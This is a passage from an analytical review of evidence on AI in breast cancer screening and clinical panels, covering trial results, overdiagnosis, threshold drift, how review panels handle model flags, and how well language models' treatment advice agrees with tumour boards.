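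The finding that the model did not increase recalls therefore depends entirely on the adjustment. The researchers had to change their analysis plan when they learned how radiologists were using the software, and they chose the new method because it gave unbiased results in simulations. They also repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the model and found an effect of 0.8%, close to the expected zero, but with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. Eisemann and colleagues conclude that no bias remained, although an interval that wide can't exclude a bias of several points.

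The adjustment also treats all untagged examinations alike. Among these, 3.7% in the model group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. If that difference remained after the researchers accounted for who read the examinations, it would slightly favour the model.

The alerts provide evidence that doesn't depend on the weighting. The 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted an alert amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. But the other radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway, so the alerts may not have added all 204 to the total.

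### Better detection or overdiagnosis?

Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would have harmed them. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy without benefit, but her diagnosis still counts as a success when screening is judged by the number of cancers found.

Overdiagnosis is most likely with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts. Some cases become invasive and others never do. In PRAIM, detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. DCIS therefore made up more than half of the additional cancers.

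The extra cancers found in MASAI look relatively serious, and so more worth finding. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues found 12 more high-grade in situ cancers but no increase in low-grade ones. They also found 21 more invasive cancers of subtypes other than luminal A, which is usually the slowest-growing.

The European panel concludes that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But cancers that would never have spread also tend to be small and confined to the breast when screening finds them, so the increase in aggressive subtypes is better evidence against overdiagnosis than size or spread.

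A more direct check is to count all the cancers in each group over time. Because MASAI assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should eventually develop a harmful cancer. If the model only finds these cancers earlier, each extra one found at screening should mean one fewer found later in the model group. So far, the model group has had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 65 could be cancers that the control group's next screens will find or cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and part of the difference could be chance.

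The rise in sensitivity does not resolve this, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. If all 76 extra cancers were harmless and the model prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338 of 431), accounting for most of the reported improvement.

Records from England support the idea that a model can find some cancers early. In the first study of the AIMS programme, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's model on old mammograms, and it flagged 25% of the women whose cancer appeared only at the next screen, three years later. In about half of those cases it marked the exact place. Some next-round cancers may be harmless, so longer follow-up of randomised groups is needed to show how much of the extra detection is useful.

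### Why pooled studies show no gain in detection

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies with about a million examinations. Their meta-analysis compares each strategy with the programme's usual reading, so a ratio of 1.00 means no change:

| Role of the model | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: decides how many radiologists read, if any | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
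| Replaces one of the readers | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Shows marks or scores to radiologists | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |
| All strategies | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) |

Triage looks best because it reduced recalls and, in most studies, cut first-round readings by 44% to 70%. Replacing a reader with a model also halved those readings in most studies, but it often sent many more cases to arbitration.

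The overall ratio of 1.01 seems to conflict with the gains in MASAI and PRAIM. The most likely reason is that the majority of the 13 studies replayed old records, which usually means that cancers the original readers missed don't count as detections for the model. The researchers in the triage studies also set their thresholds to keep detection unchanged, so a ratio near 1.00 was almost guaranteed.

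The meta-analysis includes MASAI's interim results but not its final ones, and it doesn't pool PRAIM's results. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that, at the interim stage, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The Córdoba trial described earlier also found more cancers when the model was in live use, but recalls rose. Among women who had ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, the strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points, according to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026).

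### Would the model have done as well alone?

In MASAI, radiologists working with a model found more cancers, with less work, than pairs of radiologists without one. The trial can't rule out that the model alone would have found just as many with no more false alarms, in which case the radiologists added nothing to accuracy. The researchers did not run the model on the control group's mammograms, but someone could still do so and compare its flags with the 355 cancers later found in that group.

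ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), is one of the few live studies with a figure for the model alone. Two radiologists and a model all read the mammograms of 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare several combinations on the same women. The meta-analysis by Sossavi, Roy and Molière gives the results:

| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled per 1,000 |
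|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 29.3 |
| Model alone | 4.43 | 15.5 |
| One radiologist and the model | 4.70 | 28.0 |
| Two radiologists and the model | 4.84 | 31 |

The radiologist and the model together did better than two radiologists on both measures. Compared with the model alone, they found about 15 more cancers among all the women screened but recalled about 700 more women. That counts as synergy only if a screening service would accept about 46 more recalls for each additional cancer found. Even then, the model might have found the same cancers without a radiologist if its threshold had been lower. The model was also not entirely alone, because radiologists met to discuss the cases it flagged before any recall.

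The AIMS study was a larger comparison, but it used old records. Among the 115,973 women described earlier, the model had higher sensitivity than the first reader but slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). For every 1,000 women, the model flagged 9.3 with cancer, compared with 7.5 for the reader, but it also raised about eight more false alarms.

The model's advantage depended on whether the woman had been screened before. At first screens, it flagged 7.1% of women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers. At later screens, it flagged more women than the reader. This could be because readers had earlier mammograms for comparison at later screens and this model did not. A team might therefore do better by giving the model more weight at first screens.

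The model's sensitivity may overstate what it would achieve in practice. It flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but marked the cancer's exact location in only 58% of those cases, or about 15% of all interval cancers. If the service recalled a woman because of a harmless spot elsewhere, it might still miss her cancer.

Kelly and colleagues also simulated a team in which the model replaced the second reader. The team flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but did not flag 40 that they had caught. Before arbitration, it detected 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 9.3 for the model alone. Some gain is to be expected, because a second reader who can also flag cases will usually catch more cancers and raise more false alarms. The team needed 46% fewer readings before arbitration and 60% more during it, which reduced total reading time by 32%.

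The next large trial, EDITH, will also test the model only alongside human readers. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that nearly 700,000 women are due to take part at 30 British sites over three years. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer Earlier* reports that the trial will randomly assign women to standard reading or one of two groups with AI assistance, and that at least one human expert will look at every image. The researchers could still estimate the model's own accuracy by running it on the standard group's mammograms without showing the readers its results.

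### When the threshold goes out of date

A model's score can divide the work properly only if a given score keeps the same meaning. That meaning can easily change, as it did in the live phase of the AIMS study. Between November 2023 and February 2024, Google's model processed mammograms from 9,266 women at two London services, and readers did not see its output. The model flagged far more women than the readers recalled, and the researchers had to raise its thresholds after about two weeks.

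The original thresholds were based on mammograms from around 2016, and the services had since introduced newer machines. In the older records, the model flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women, and the mix of patients had changed.

The model still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts. Its area under the curve, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen breast with cancer above a healthy one, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. But the scores had shifted, so the old threshold was in the wrong place for the new data.

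The researchers could not wait years for outcomes, so they used the share of women flagged as a guide, aiming to keep it within two percentage points of the first reader's. With the new thresholds, one service met this target (6.7% against 4.7%) and the other missed it (10.0% against 4.7%). The share flagged also can't show whether the model is missing cancers. The two services found only 73 cancers during the period. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking whether accuracy is maintained within a particular group of women takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

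If a new machine raised the scores under a division of work like MASAI's, more examinations would go to two radiologists, and the service would soon notice the extra work. If it lowered them, some cancers would move from two readers to one, and the only immediate sign would be a lighter workload.

Software updates can have similar effects. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study, compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a model. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did not improve on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM. A service that buys the current version of either product is therefore buying a version the trial did not test, and it should check the thresholds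 on its own recent mammograms before using the scores to assign mammograms to readers.

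## What does a review panel add when a reader and a model disagree?

A model that replaces the second reader creates more disagreements than a human colleague would, and someone has to settle them. Warren and colleagues tested how real readers settle these disagreements, using the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. Of these women, 723 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the screen.

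The human arm of the study used the opinions of the two readers who had originally examined each mammogram. The model arm replaced the second reader's opinion with the output of Google's model. When a centre's rules called for arbitration, two of 22 accredited readers reviewed the case together and agreed on a decision. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall.

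The pairs made 8,732 decisions, none of which affected anyone's care. Each pair saw the current images, any images from the previous round and the human readers' notes. In the model arm, the pairs also saw boxes around the areas the model had flagged as suspicious, but not its scores.

### Following the cancers through the panel

The table shows the women's progress through arbitration, with counts calculated from the study's percentages. "Later cancers" are interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen.

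| | Flagged before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two human readers** | | | |
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 7% |
| Later cancers (371) | 51 | 21 | 59% |
| Healthy women (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | 60% |
| **One reader and the model** | | | |
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 349 | 325 | 7% |
| Later cancers (371) | 124 | 31 | 75% |
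| Healthy women (44,879) | about 5,300 | about 1,440 | 73% |

Before arbitration, the reader and the model flagged 70 more women with cancer than the two human readers did, but after arbitration the difference fell to nine. In the model arm, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% but cut sensitivity for interval cancers from 32.4% to 8.8%.

Final accuracy was no worse with the model than with two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% in the model arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from −0.7 to +3.2 percentage points, so the study does not show that the model helped find more cancers.

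The panels kept 93% of the cancers that the services had originally found. But they dropped women whose cancer was found later about as often as they dropped healthy women, so they could not tell the two groups apart. The same was true in the human arm, where no model was involved, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation.

The team also recalled fewer women than the model alone would have. By the study's figures, the model flagged about 437 women with cancer and 3,100 healthy women, while the team recalled 356 and 1,440 after arbitration. The team avoided about 20 needless recalls for each additional woman with cancer it missed. This is a trade between two kinds of error rather than synergy, and a stricter threshold for the model might have produced a similar trade without a panel.

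### Did the panels reject correct advice?

In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the study, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the model's correct recalls of 93 women with cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screen.

These recalls were correct in the sense that each woman had or later developed cancer, but a flag in the wrong place might not have led doctors to it. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women:

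| What the model marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer in at least one view, plus other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not the cancer | 36 |

The panels clearly rejected good advice in 24 cases, and arguably in 48. In the other 36, they may have been right that the area in the box was harmless.

The panels also had earlier mammograms, which the model did not use, for 75% of the 93 women. Across all cases that went to arbitration in the model arm, about half had earlier mammograms. Readers said these images changed their decision in about two thirds of the cases that had them, or roughly 46 of the 93.

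Other models have marked the wrong place on mammograms taken before an interval cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that a model marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. The model in that study gave a raised score to 10 of 18 interval cancers but marked a different part of the breast in seven of those 10.

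Warren and colleagues' panels correctly overruled the model for 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged. Recalling everyone whose flag the panels dismissed would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each woman with cancer, or 48 if only correctly marked cancers count. The model arm's actual recalls included four needless ones for each cancer.

The 13 cancers from the original screen look like the plainest mistakes because the original services had recalled every one of those women. For the same reason, a second set of panels could only match the original record or do worse, and the panels in the human arm dropped 26 such cancers without any model.

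The display gave the panels little help in identifying the correct flags. It showed no scores, so they couldn't distinguish a box that barely passed the threshold from one the model rated as highly suspicious. In the 93 dismissed cases, the model had also drawn an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. Readers had watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 cases with known outcomes, but only one of the 22 had used AI before. In a later survey, 12 of 21 said the model was unreliable because it flagged too many calcium deposits.

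### Do panels hold a model to a stricter standard?

ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study described earlier, offers a more direct comparison, because radiologists discussed every case that either of two radiologists or the model had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the first two columns below, and multiplying them gives the third:

| Who flagged the case | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 cases discussed |
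|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Model only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the model | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and the model | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists and the model | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Radiologists recalled women a third as often when only the model had flagged them as when only one radiologist had, yet the cases flagged only by the model yielded twice as many cancers per case discussed. They also recalled more women flagged by two radiologists than women flagged by one radiologist and the model, although there were far more cancers among the women flagged by one radiologist and the model. The radiologists seem to have given too much weight to agreement with each other and too little to agreement with the model.

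The high cancer rate among recalled women does not prove that the radiologists should have recalled more of the women the model flagged. The radiologists may have picked out the few obvious cancers and correctly dismissed the rest. The researchers point out that the signs the model detects may be harder for radiologists to see. Data on interval cancers among the dismissed women would help settle this, but AuntMinnie reported that the follow-up was still to come.

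### When the model can only add cases

In GEMINI, the model could only add cases for review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covers 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Routine double reading found 106 cancers among them. Two or three senior readers reviewed the 1,345 extra cases the model flagged, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers, seven of them invasive.

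One in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same rate as for the centre's routine recalls. For four of the 11 women, a third reader had already considered the images in ordinary arbitration and decided against a recall. The outcome may have changed because of the model's boxes, the new reviewers, or their instructions to recall women with subtle signs as well as obvious ones.

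Two other programmes added a model to double reading in a similar way. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian programme that used an AI system from the same company as GEMINI's. That company employed several of the researchers. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), every examination with Transpara's top score went to a German screening unit's consensus meeting.

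| Programme | Extra cases reviewed | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Needless recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Hungary, pilot at four sites | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 0.7 |
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 | 10 | 13.9 |

The German meeting recalled about 17% of the extra cases, while the other panels recalled 2% to 4%. It found a similar number of cancers but caused many more false alarms. The nine extra invasive cancers it found were all of a type that usually grows slowly, which raises the question of overdiagnosis discussed earlier.

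These programmes appear more successful than the London study partly because they count only the cancers that the panels found. GEMINI has no results yet on interval cancers among the 1,290 women whose flags the senior readers dismissed. In the London study, about 3.4% of the women whose flags were dismissed had a later cancer. At the same rate, about 40 of the women in GEMINI whose flags were dismissed would have a later cancer, in addition to the 11 women whose cancers the reviewers found. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and involved different women.

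### When a panel filters errors and when it cancels the model's gain

A panel filters errors well when it can check a flag against visible evidence that the model missed or misread. GEMINI's reviewers usually had such a reason for dismissing a case. In 54% of dismissals, comparison with earlier images showed no notable change, and in another 30% the marked area looked benign. Calcium in blood vessels explained 7%, and scars or other effects of surgery explained 3%.

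The same panel cancels the model's gain when the model detects a sign that people can't see. A reader who finds nothing suspicious in the area the model marked can't tell an early cancer from a false alarm, so she will dismiss most of both. If she trusted the model more, she would recall more false alarms along with more cancers.

Raising the threshold can reduce the false alarms the panel has to reject. In GEMINI, a stricter threshold would have cut the extra reviews from 1,345 to 896 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. In routine use in Hungary, a stricter threshold would have cut them from 1,186 to 457, also missing one cancer. Both results come from simulations, which assume that reviewers would have made the same decisions with fewer cases.

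Warren and colleagues suggest recalling patients without panel review when the model's score is very high. The panel could then no longer dismiss cancers among these cases, but it also could not stop the false alarms. This would help only if the highest scores were reliable enough, which a service could check on old mammograms with known outcomes.

Another possibility, mentioned by Warren and colleagues, is to offer some women earlier follow-up or additional imaging, as a step between a recall and a three-year wait. In the London figures, about 3.9% of women had a cancer within 39 months when a panel had dismissed the model's flag, compared with 0.6% of those whom neither the first reader nor the model had flagged. Women with a dismissed flag were therefore still at higher risk. Earlier follow-up or additional imaging could find cancers that a panel can't see on the mammogram, but nobody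 in the study received either, so it can't show how many cancers they would find or how many healthy women would have extra tests.

*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* simulated the opposite arrangement, in which a model filters the panel's recalls. The model reviewed 2,257 examinations that readers had recalled. At one threshold, it would have prevented 30% of the needless recalls but missed about 17 more of the 305 cancers, lowering sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%.

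### The cost in time

Replacing the second reader with the model halved the number of first-round readings in the London study, from 91,204 to 45,602. The saving would be about 46% in practice, because the model could not be used for 8.7% of the women, such as those with implants, who would still need two readers.

Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, but the increase depended on each centre's rules. They rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall.

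Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as a single reading. Under the same assumption, the published counts give a fall of 34%, from the equivalent of 108,449 readings in the human arm (91,204 + 5 × 3,449) to 72,017 in the model arm (45,602 + 5 × 5,283). An arbitration would have to take about 25 times as much reader time as a single reading before the extra arbitrations used up all the time saved.

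However, if a service relies on a few senior staff for arbitration, more than doubling their caseload could delay results even when other readers have time to spare.

In GEMINI, a researcher timed the extra reviews with a stopwatch. The panel took 30 seconds or less for 63% of them and between 30 and 60 seconds for another 27%. Even if every timed review had taken the longest time in its band, the total would have been about 18 hours, or less than two hours for each extra cancer found. With three reviewers present, that would be up to five hours of staff time per cancer.

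The reviewers tended to spend longer on the women they recalled, which is some evidence that their quick dismissals weren't careless. They recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose review took up to 30 seconds and 17% of those whose review took one to two minutes.

GEMINI also simulated a way to offset this extra work. The model would replace the second reader only when neither it nor the first reader flagged the woman for recall, and senior readers would still review the model's extra flags. Total readings would fall by 31% if one senior reader did each extra review and by 19% if three did. The service would still detect all 11 extra cancers, and the recall rate would hardly change.

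### Panels for lung and heart disease

Doctors also use panels to diagnose interstitial lung disease, a group of more than 200 conditions that scar or inflame the lungs. Lung physicians, radiologists and sometimes pathologists discuss each patient and agree on a diagnosis. According to *Diagnosing interstitial lung disease by multidisciplinary discussion*, these meetings improve agreement and confidence, which researchers use as stand-ins for accuracy. A model could raise agreement and confidence without making the diagnosis more accurate.

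*A Machine Learning System to Indicate Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Non-Invasively* (Ahmad, Mooney and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger reference standard. About 83 of its 300 patients had idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. A separate panel had made the final diagnosis using follow-up and, for 95% of patients, tissue from surgery. Five experts then judged each case from information available before surgery, while a program called Fibresolve analysed only the CT scan.

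Fibresolve identified 41% of the patients with the disease, while the experts identified 13%. The program's specificity was 87%, somewhat lower than the experts', but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison put the experts at a disadvantage because almost all the patients had gone on to surgery, which doctors usually reserve for cases they can't settle from a scan. The experts also had to follow a guideline that sets strict conditions for diagnosing the disease without tissue. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes Fibresolve.

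The experts never saw Fibresolve's output, so the study did not test a team. It suggests that a team might gain when the experts cannot make a diagnosis. Among patients with detailed scans whom the experts could not diagnose, the program had a diagnostic yield of 53% and a specificity of 86%.

In *Deep‐Learning Algorithm Diagnostic Support for Usual Interstitial Pneumonia Pattern Recognition*, Fermoyle, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) showed a model's output to individual clinicians rather than panels. The 312 radiologists and lung physicians assessed CT scans from 203 patients, then saw the model's probabilities and could revise their answers. For the scan pattern most typical of pulmonary fibrosis, a measure of agreement rose from 0.54 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

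Agreement would have risen even if the model had been wrong, because everyone was moving towards the same output. The better evidence is that the revised scores predicted survival without a transplant more accurately for three of the four scan patterns, though less accurately for the fourth. No group took a second look without the model.

Studies have mainly used cardiac teams, which choose between treatments such as stents and bypass surgery, as the standard for judging a model. *Comparing AI-Driven and Heart Team Decision-Making in Multivessel Coronary Artery Disease* (Migliaro, Celotto and colleagues, 2025) and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Treatment Decision-Making* (Mola, Yıldırım and Gül, 2025) both measured how often ChatGPT agreed with such a team. As with tumour boards, the rate of agreement can't show whether the team or the model was right.

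None of these lung and heart studies gave a panel a model's output and then checked the panel's decisions against an independent standard. Such a test could use Ahmad and colleagues' 300 cases. A new panel could diagnose each patient before and after seeing Fibresolve's result, while a comparison panel diagnosed each patient twice without seeing it.

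## How do language models compare with tumour boards?

Researchers usually test a language model's treatment advice by comparing it with a tumour board's decision. The comparison is less informative when the boards' decisions are poor or inconsistent.

### How reliable is a tumour board?

Boards often change the treating doctor's plan. *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations* covers 216 patients at one hospital, where the board added to the surgeon's plan in 38.4% of cases and replaced it in 25.0%. The board moved only five patients between curative care and palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. *Impact of GI Tumor Board on Patient Management and Adherence to Guidelines* cites studies in which boards changed 20% and 11% of plans, and *Multicentre clinical radiotherapy audit in rectal cancer* cites a range of 20% to 50%. None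 of these figures show whether the new plans were better.

Different boards can also give the same patient different advice. In *The sarcoma ring trial*, 21 German-speaking centres judged the same five cases of soft-tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. Specialists within each centre nearly always agreed, but agreement between centres was low. The paper describes a British study by Tirotta and colleagues, in which 12 centres considered 21 patients with sarcomas at the back of the abdomen. For 11 of those patients, some centres recommended surgery aimed at a cure and others palliative treatment.

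In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, boards received identical records and scans of real lung cancer patients but still gave different treatment advice. The researchers chose patients whose cancer stage was open to debate, so boards probably disagree less often about routine cases.

Doctors and patients don't always follow a board's advice. *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions* examined 3,815 cases at the University Hospital Bonn. Doctors carried out 80.1% of the recommendations and departed from 8.3%. Of the departures, 36.5% were due to the patient's wishes, 26% to the patient's death, and 24.1% to a doctor's decision based on other illnesses or side effects. So some of the boards' advice did not suit the patient, or no longer did by the time treatment was due.

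No one has shown that tumour boards' decisions themselves make patients live longer. Nikitaras and colleagues cite research that links boards with better adherence to guidelines and better outcomes, but very ill patients may never reach a board, which would make boards look more effective than they are.

### What concordance and kappa measure

Concordance, or how often the model and the board agree, includes agreement by chance. Suppose a board and a model each recommend surgery for 80% of patients and chemotherapy for the rest, choosing the patients at random. They both pick surgery for 64% of patients and both pick chemotherapy for 4%, so their concordance is 68%.

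Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

*Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (Dogan, Bartin and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with a Turkish board on 100 patients and reported a concordance of 76.4% and a κ, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.764. The paper's table of decisions supports the κ but gives a concordance of 84%, because the board and the model gave the same advice for 84 patients. The board recommended treatment before surgery, such as chemotherapy, for 45 patients and the model did so for 37, so by chance both would recommend it for 0.45 × 0.37, or 16.7%, of patients. Adding the equivalent figures for the other options gives a chance agreement of 32.2%, so κ is (0.84 − 0.322) / (1 − 0.322) = 0.764.

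The reported concordance of 76.4% is therefore κ written as a percentage, but at least two later papers on tumour boards cite it as a rate of agreement.

Kappa can mislead too, especially when almost every case falls into one category. If two graders each give the top mark to 90% of plans, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. If they actually agree on 82%, their kappa is zero, even though they seldom differ.

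### Why a better model can look no better

Suppose an independent standard shows that a board chose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. The table compares three invented models with that board:

| | Same advice as the board | Best treatment chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 90 |
| Model B | 80 | 76 |
| Model C | 100 | 80 |

Models A and B each match 76 of the board's 80 right decisions and repeat four of its 20 mistakes, so each has a concordance of 80%. Of the board's other 16 mistakes, model A corrects 14, while model B makes a different mistake in all 16. Model C copies every board decision, so its concordance is 100%, but it is less accurate than model A.

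When a model corrects one of the board's mistakes, its concordance with the board falls. If the board is right in 80 of 100 cases and the model agrees with it in 80, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. It would be 60% if the model shared all 20 of the board's mistakes and was wrong in all 20 disagreements, and 100% if it disagreed only where the board was wrong and was right each time.

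### Agreement from ChatGPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5

Early results varied widely. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, lists small breast cancer studies in which ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with boards 16% and 50% of the time. In another study, of 30 patients with advanced or recurrent bowel cancer, ChatGPT's agreement with the board was 86.7%. Before language models, IBM's Watson for Oncology had agreed with bowel cancer boards in 66.9% of cases in one study and 91% in another, according to Nikitaras and colleagues.

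Recent models have often scored higher, but the figures still vary:

| Cancer | Cases | Model | What had to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 125 | ChatGPT-5.2 | one of five broad treatment categories | 95.2% |
| Breast | 86 | GPT-5.5 with web search | eight decisions per patient, each counted separately | 90.8% |
| Digestive system | 100 | GPT-5, six set-ups | the board's recommendation | 78–87% |
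| Colorectal | 300 | Gemini 2.5 with guidelines | one of six treatment categories | 85.0% |
| Colorectal | 300 | MedGemma without guidelines | one of six treatment categories | 70.3% and 73.5% |
| Colorectal | 1,423 | three recent models | the board's recommendation | 62.5–65.4% |

The pancreatic result comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*. The categories covered only the general direction of treatment, not which drugs to give or in what order. The summaries stated how far the cancer had spread and whether surgeons could remove it, and these two facts largely determine the category. Liu and colleagues point out that they didn't compare the language model with a simple decision tree, so they can't tell whether it did any better.

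They also analysed only the 125 of the board's 269 cases that had complete information. If the model had matched the board in half of the other 144, its overall agreement would have been 71%.

The breast cancer figure in *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues, 2026) looks high partly because it counts single decisions rather than whole treatment plans. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the reference answers on 63 of 688 decisions. Depending on how these disagreements were spread among the 86 patients, the whole plan could have matched for between 23 and 69 patients. The model agreed perfectly on hormone treatment, radiotherapy and targeted drugs. But the researchers had based the reference answers for drugs and radiotherapy on international guidelines, and their prompt told the model to follow such guidelines. Agreement was lowest,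 at 80.2%, on breast reconstruction, which depends more on the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgement.

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google models on the same 300 patients. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, received the full text of American treatment guidelines with every case. MedGemma, a smaller model trained on medical data, did not, because the hospital's computers could not handle so much text. Gemini's κ was 0.79, compared with 0.57 and 0.61 for MedGemma at two settings for how much its answers could vary. Since only one model had the guidelines, the study can't show whether medical training or access to guidelines matters more.

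MedGemma also did poorly when the board recommended surgery or another procedure. It agreed with the board only 11% of the time at one setting and 22% at the other, compared with 70% overall.

Small choices by researchers can also change the result. *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* tested GPT-5 on 100 patients with digestive system cancers. Depending on the set-up, the model played a single specialist, simulated a whole board, or gave several answers that the researchers combined by majority vote. Majority voting did best, at 87%, compared with 83% for the simulated board, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

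### When experts grade the board as well

A study can show that a model did better than a tumour board only if it grades the board's decisions too. Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, using 100 consecutive lung cancer cases from a hospital in Split, Croatia. GPT-5-Thinking and a DeepSeek model received the written reports prepared for the board. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals then graded the board's decisions and the models' answers from 1 to 5, without labels showing the source. For half the cases, the board knew in advance that researchers would compare it with AI.

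| Average grade | Board unaware | Board aware |
|---|---|---|
| Board: overall | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5-Thinking: average of three grades | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| GPT-5-Thinking: overall usefulness | 4.82 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek: average of three grades | 4.56 | 4.54 |

Viculin and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-Thinking did better than the board in both halves. But they compared the board's single overall grade with an average of the model's grades for scans, laboratory tests and treatment. The model's grade for overall usefulness is a closer match. Using that grade instead, the model's lead is still large in the first half (0.68 points), but in the second half it falls from 0.45 points to 0.16, a lead that could be due to chance.

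The graders also disagreed about the board's decisions, giving the same grade in only 31% of cases (κ = 0.17) before they discussed their grades, and one was consistently harsher. The format may have helped the models too. GPT-5-Thinking wrote roughly 1,000 words per case under fixed headings, while the graders saw only the board's recorded decision, not its discussion. A long answer is more likely to mention everything on a grader's list, and graders may have recognised the models' answers even without labels.

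A similar study of gynaecological cancers had the opposite result. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026) had two oncologists, who again did not know the source of each plan, grade plans from a Turkish board and ChatGPT-5 for 242 patients. The board's plans averaged 93.8 out of 100 from one grader and 93.4 from the other, and the model's averaged 89.4 and 89.7. The board received the top mark in 71.4% of assessments and the model in 56.8%.

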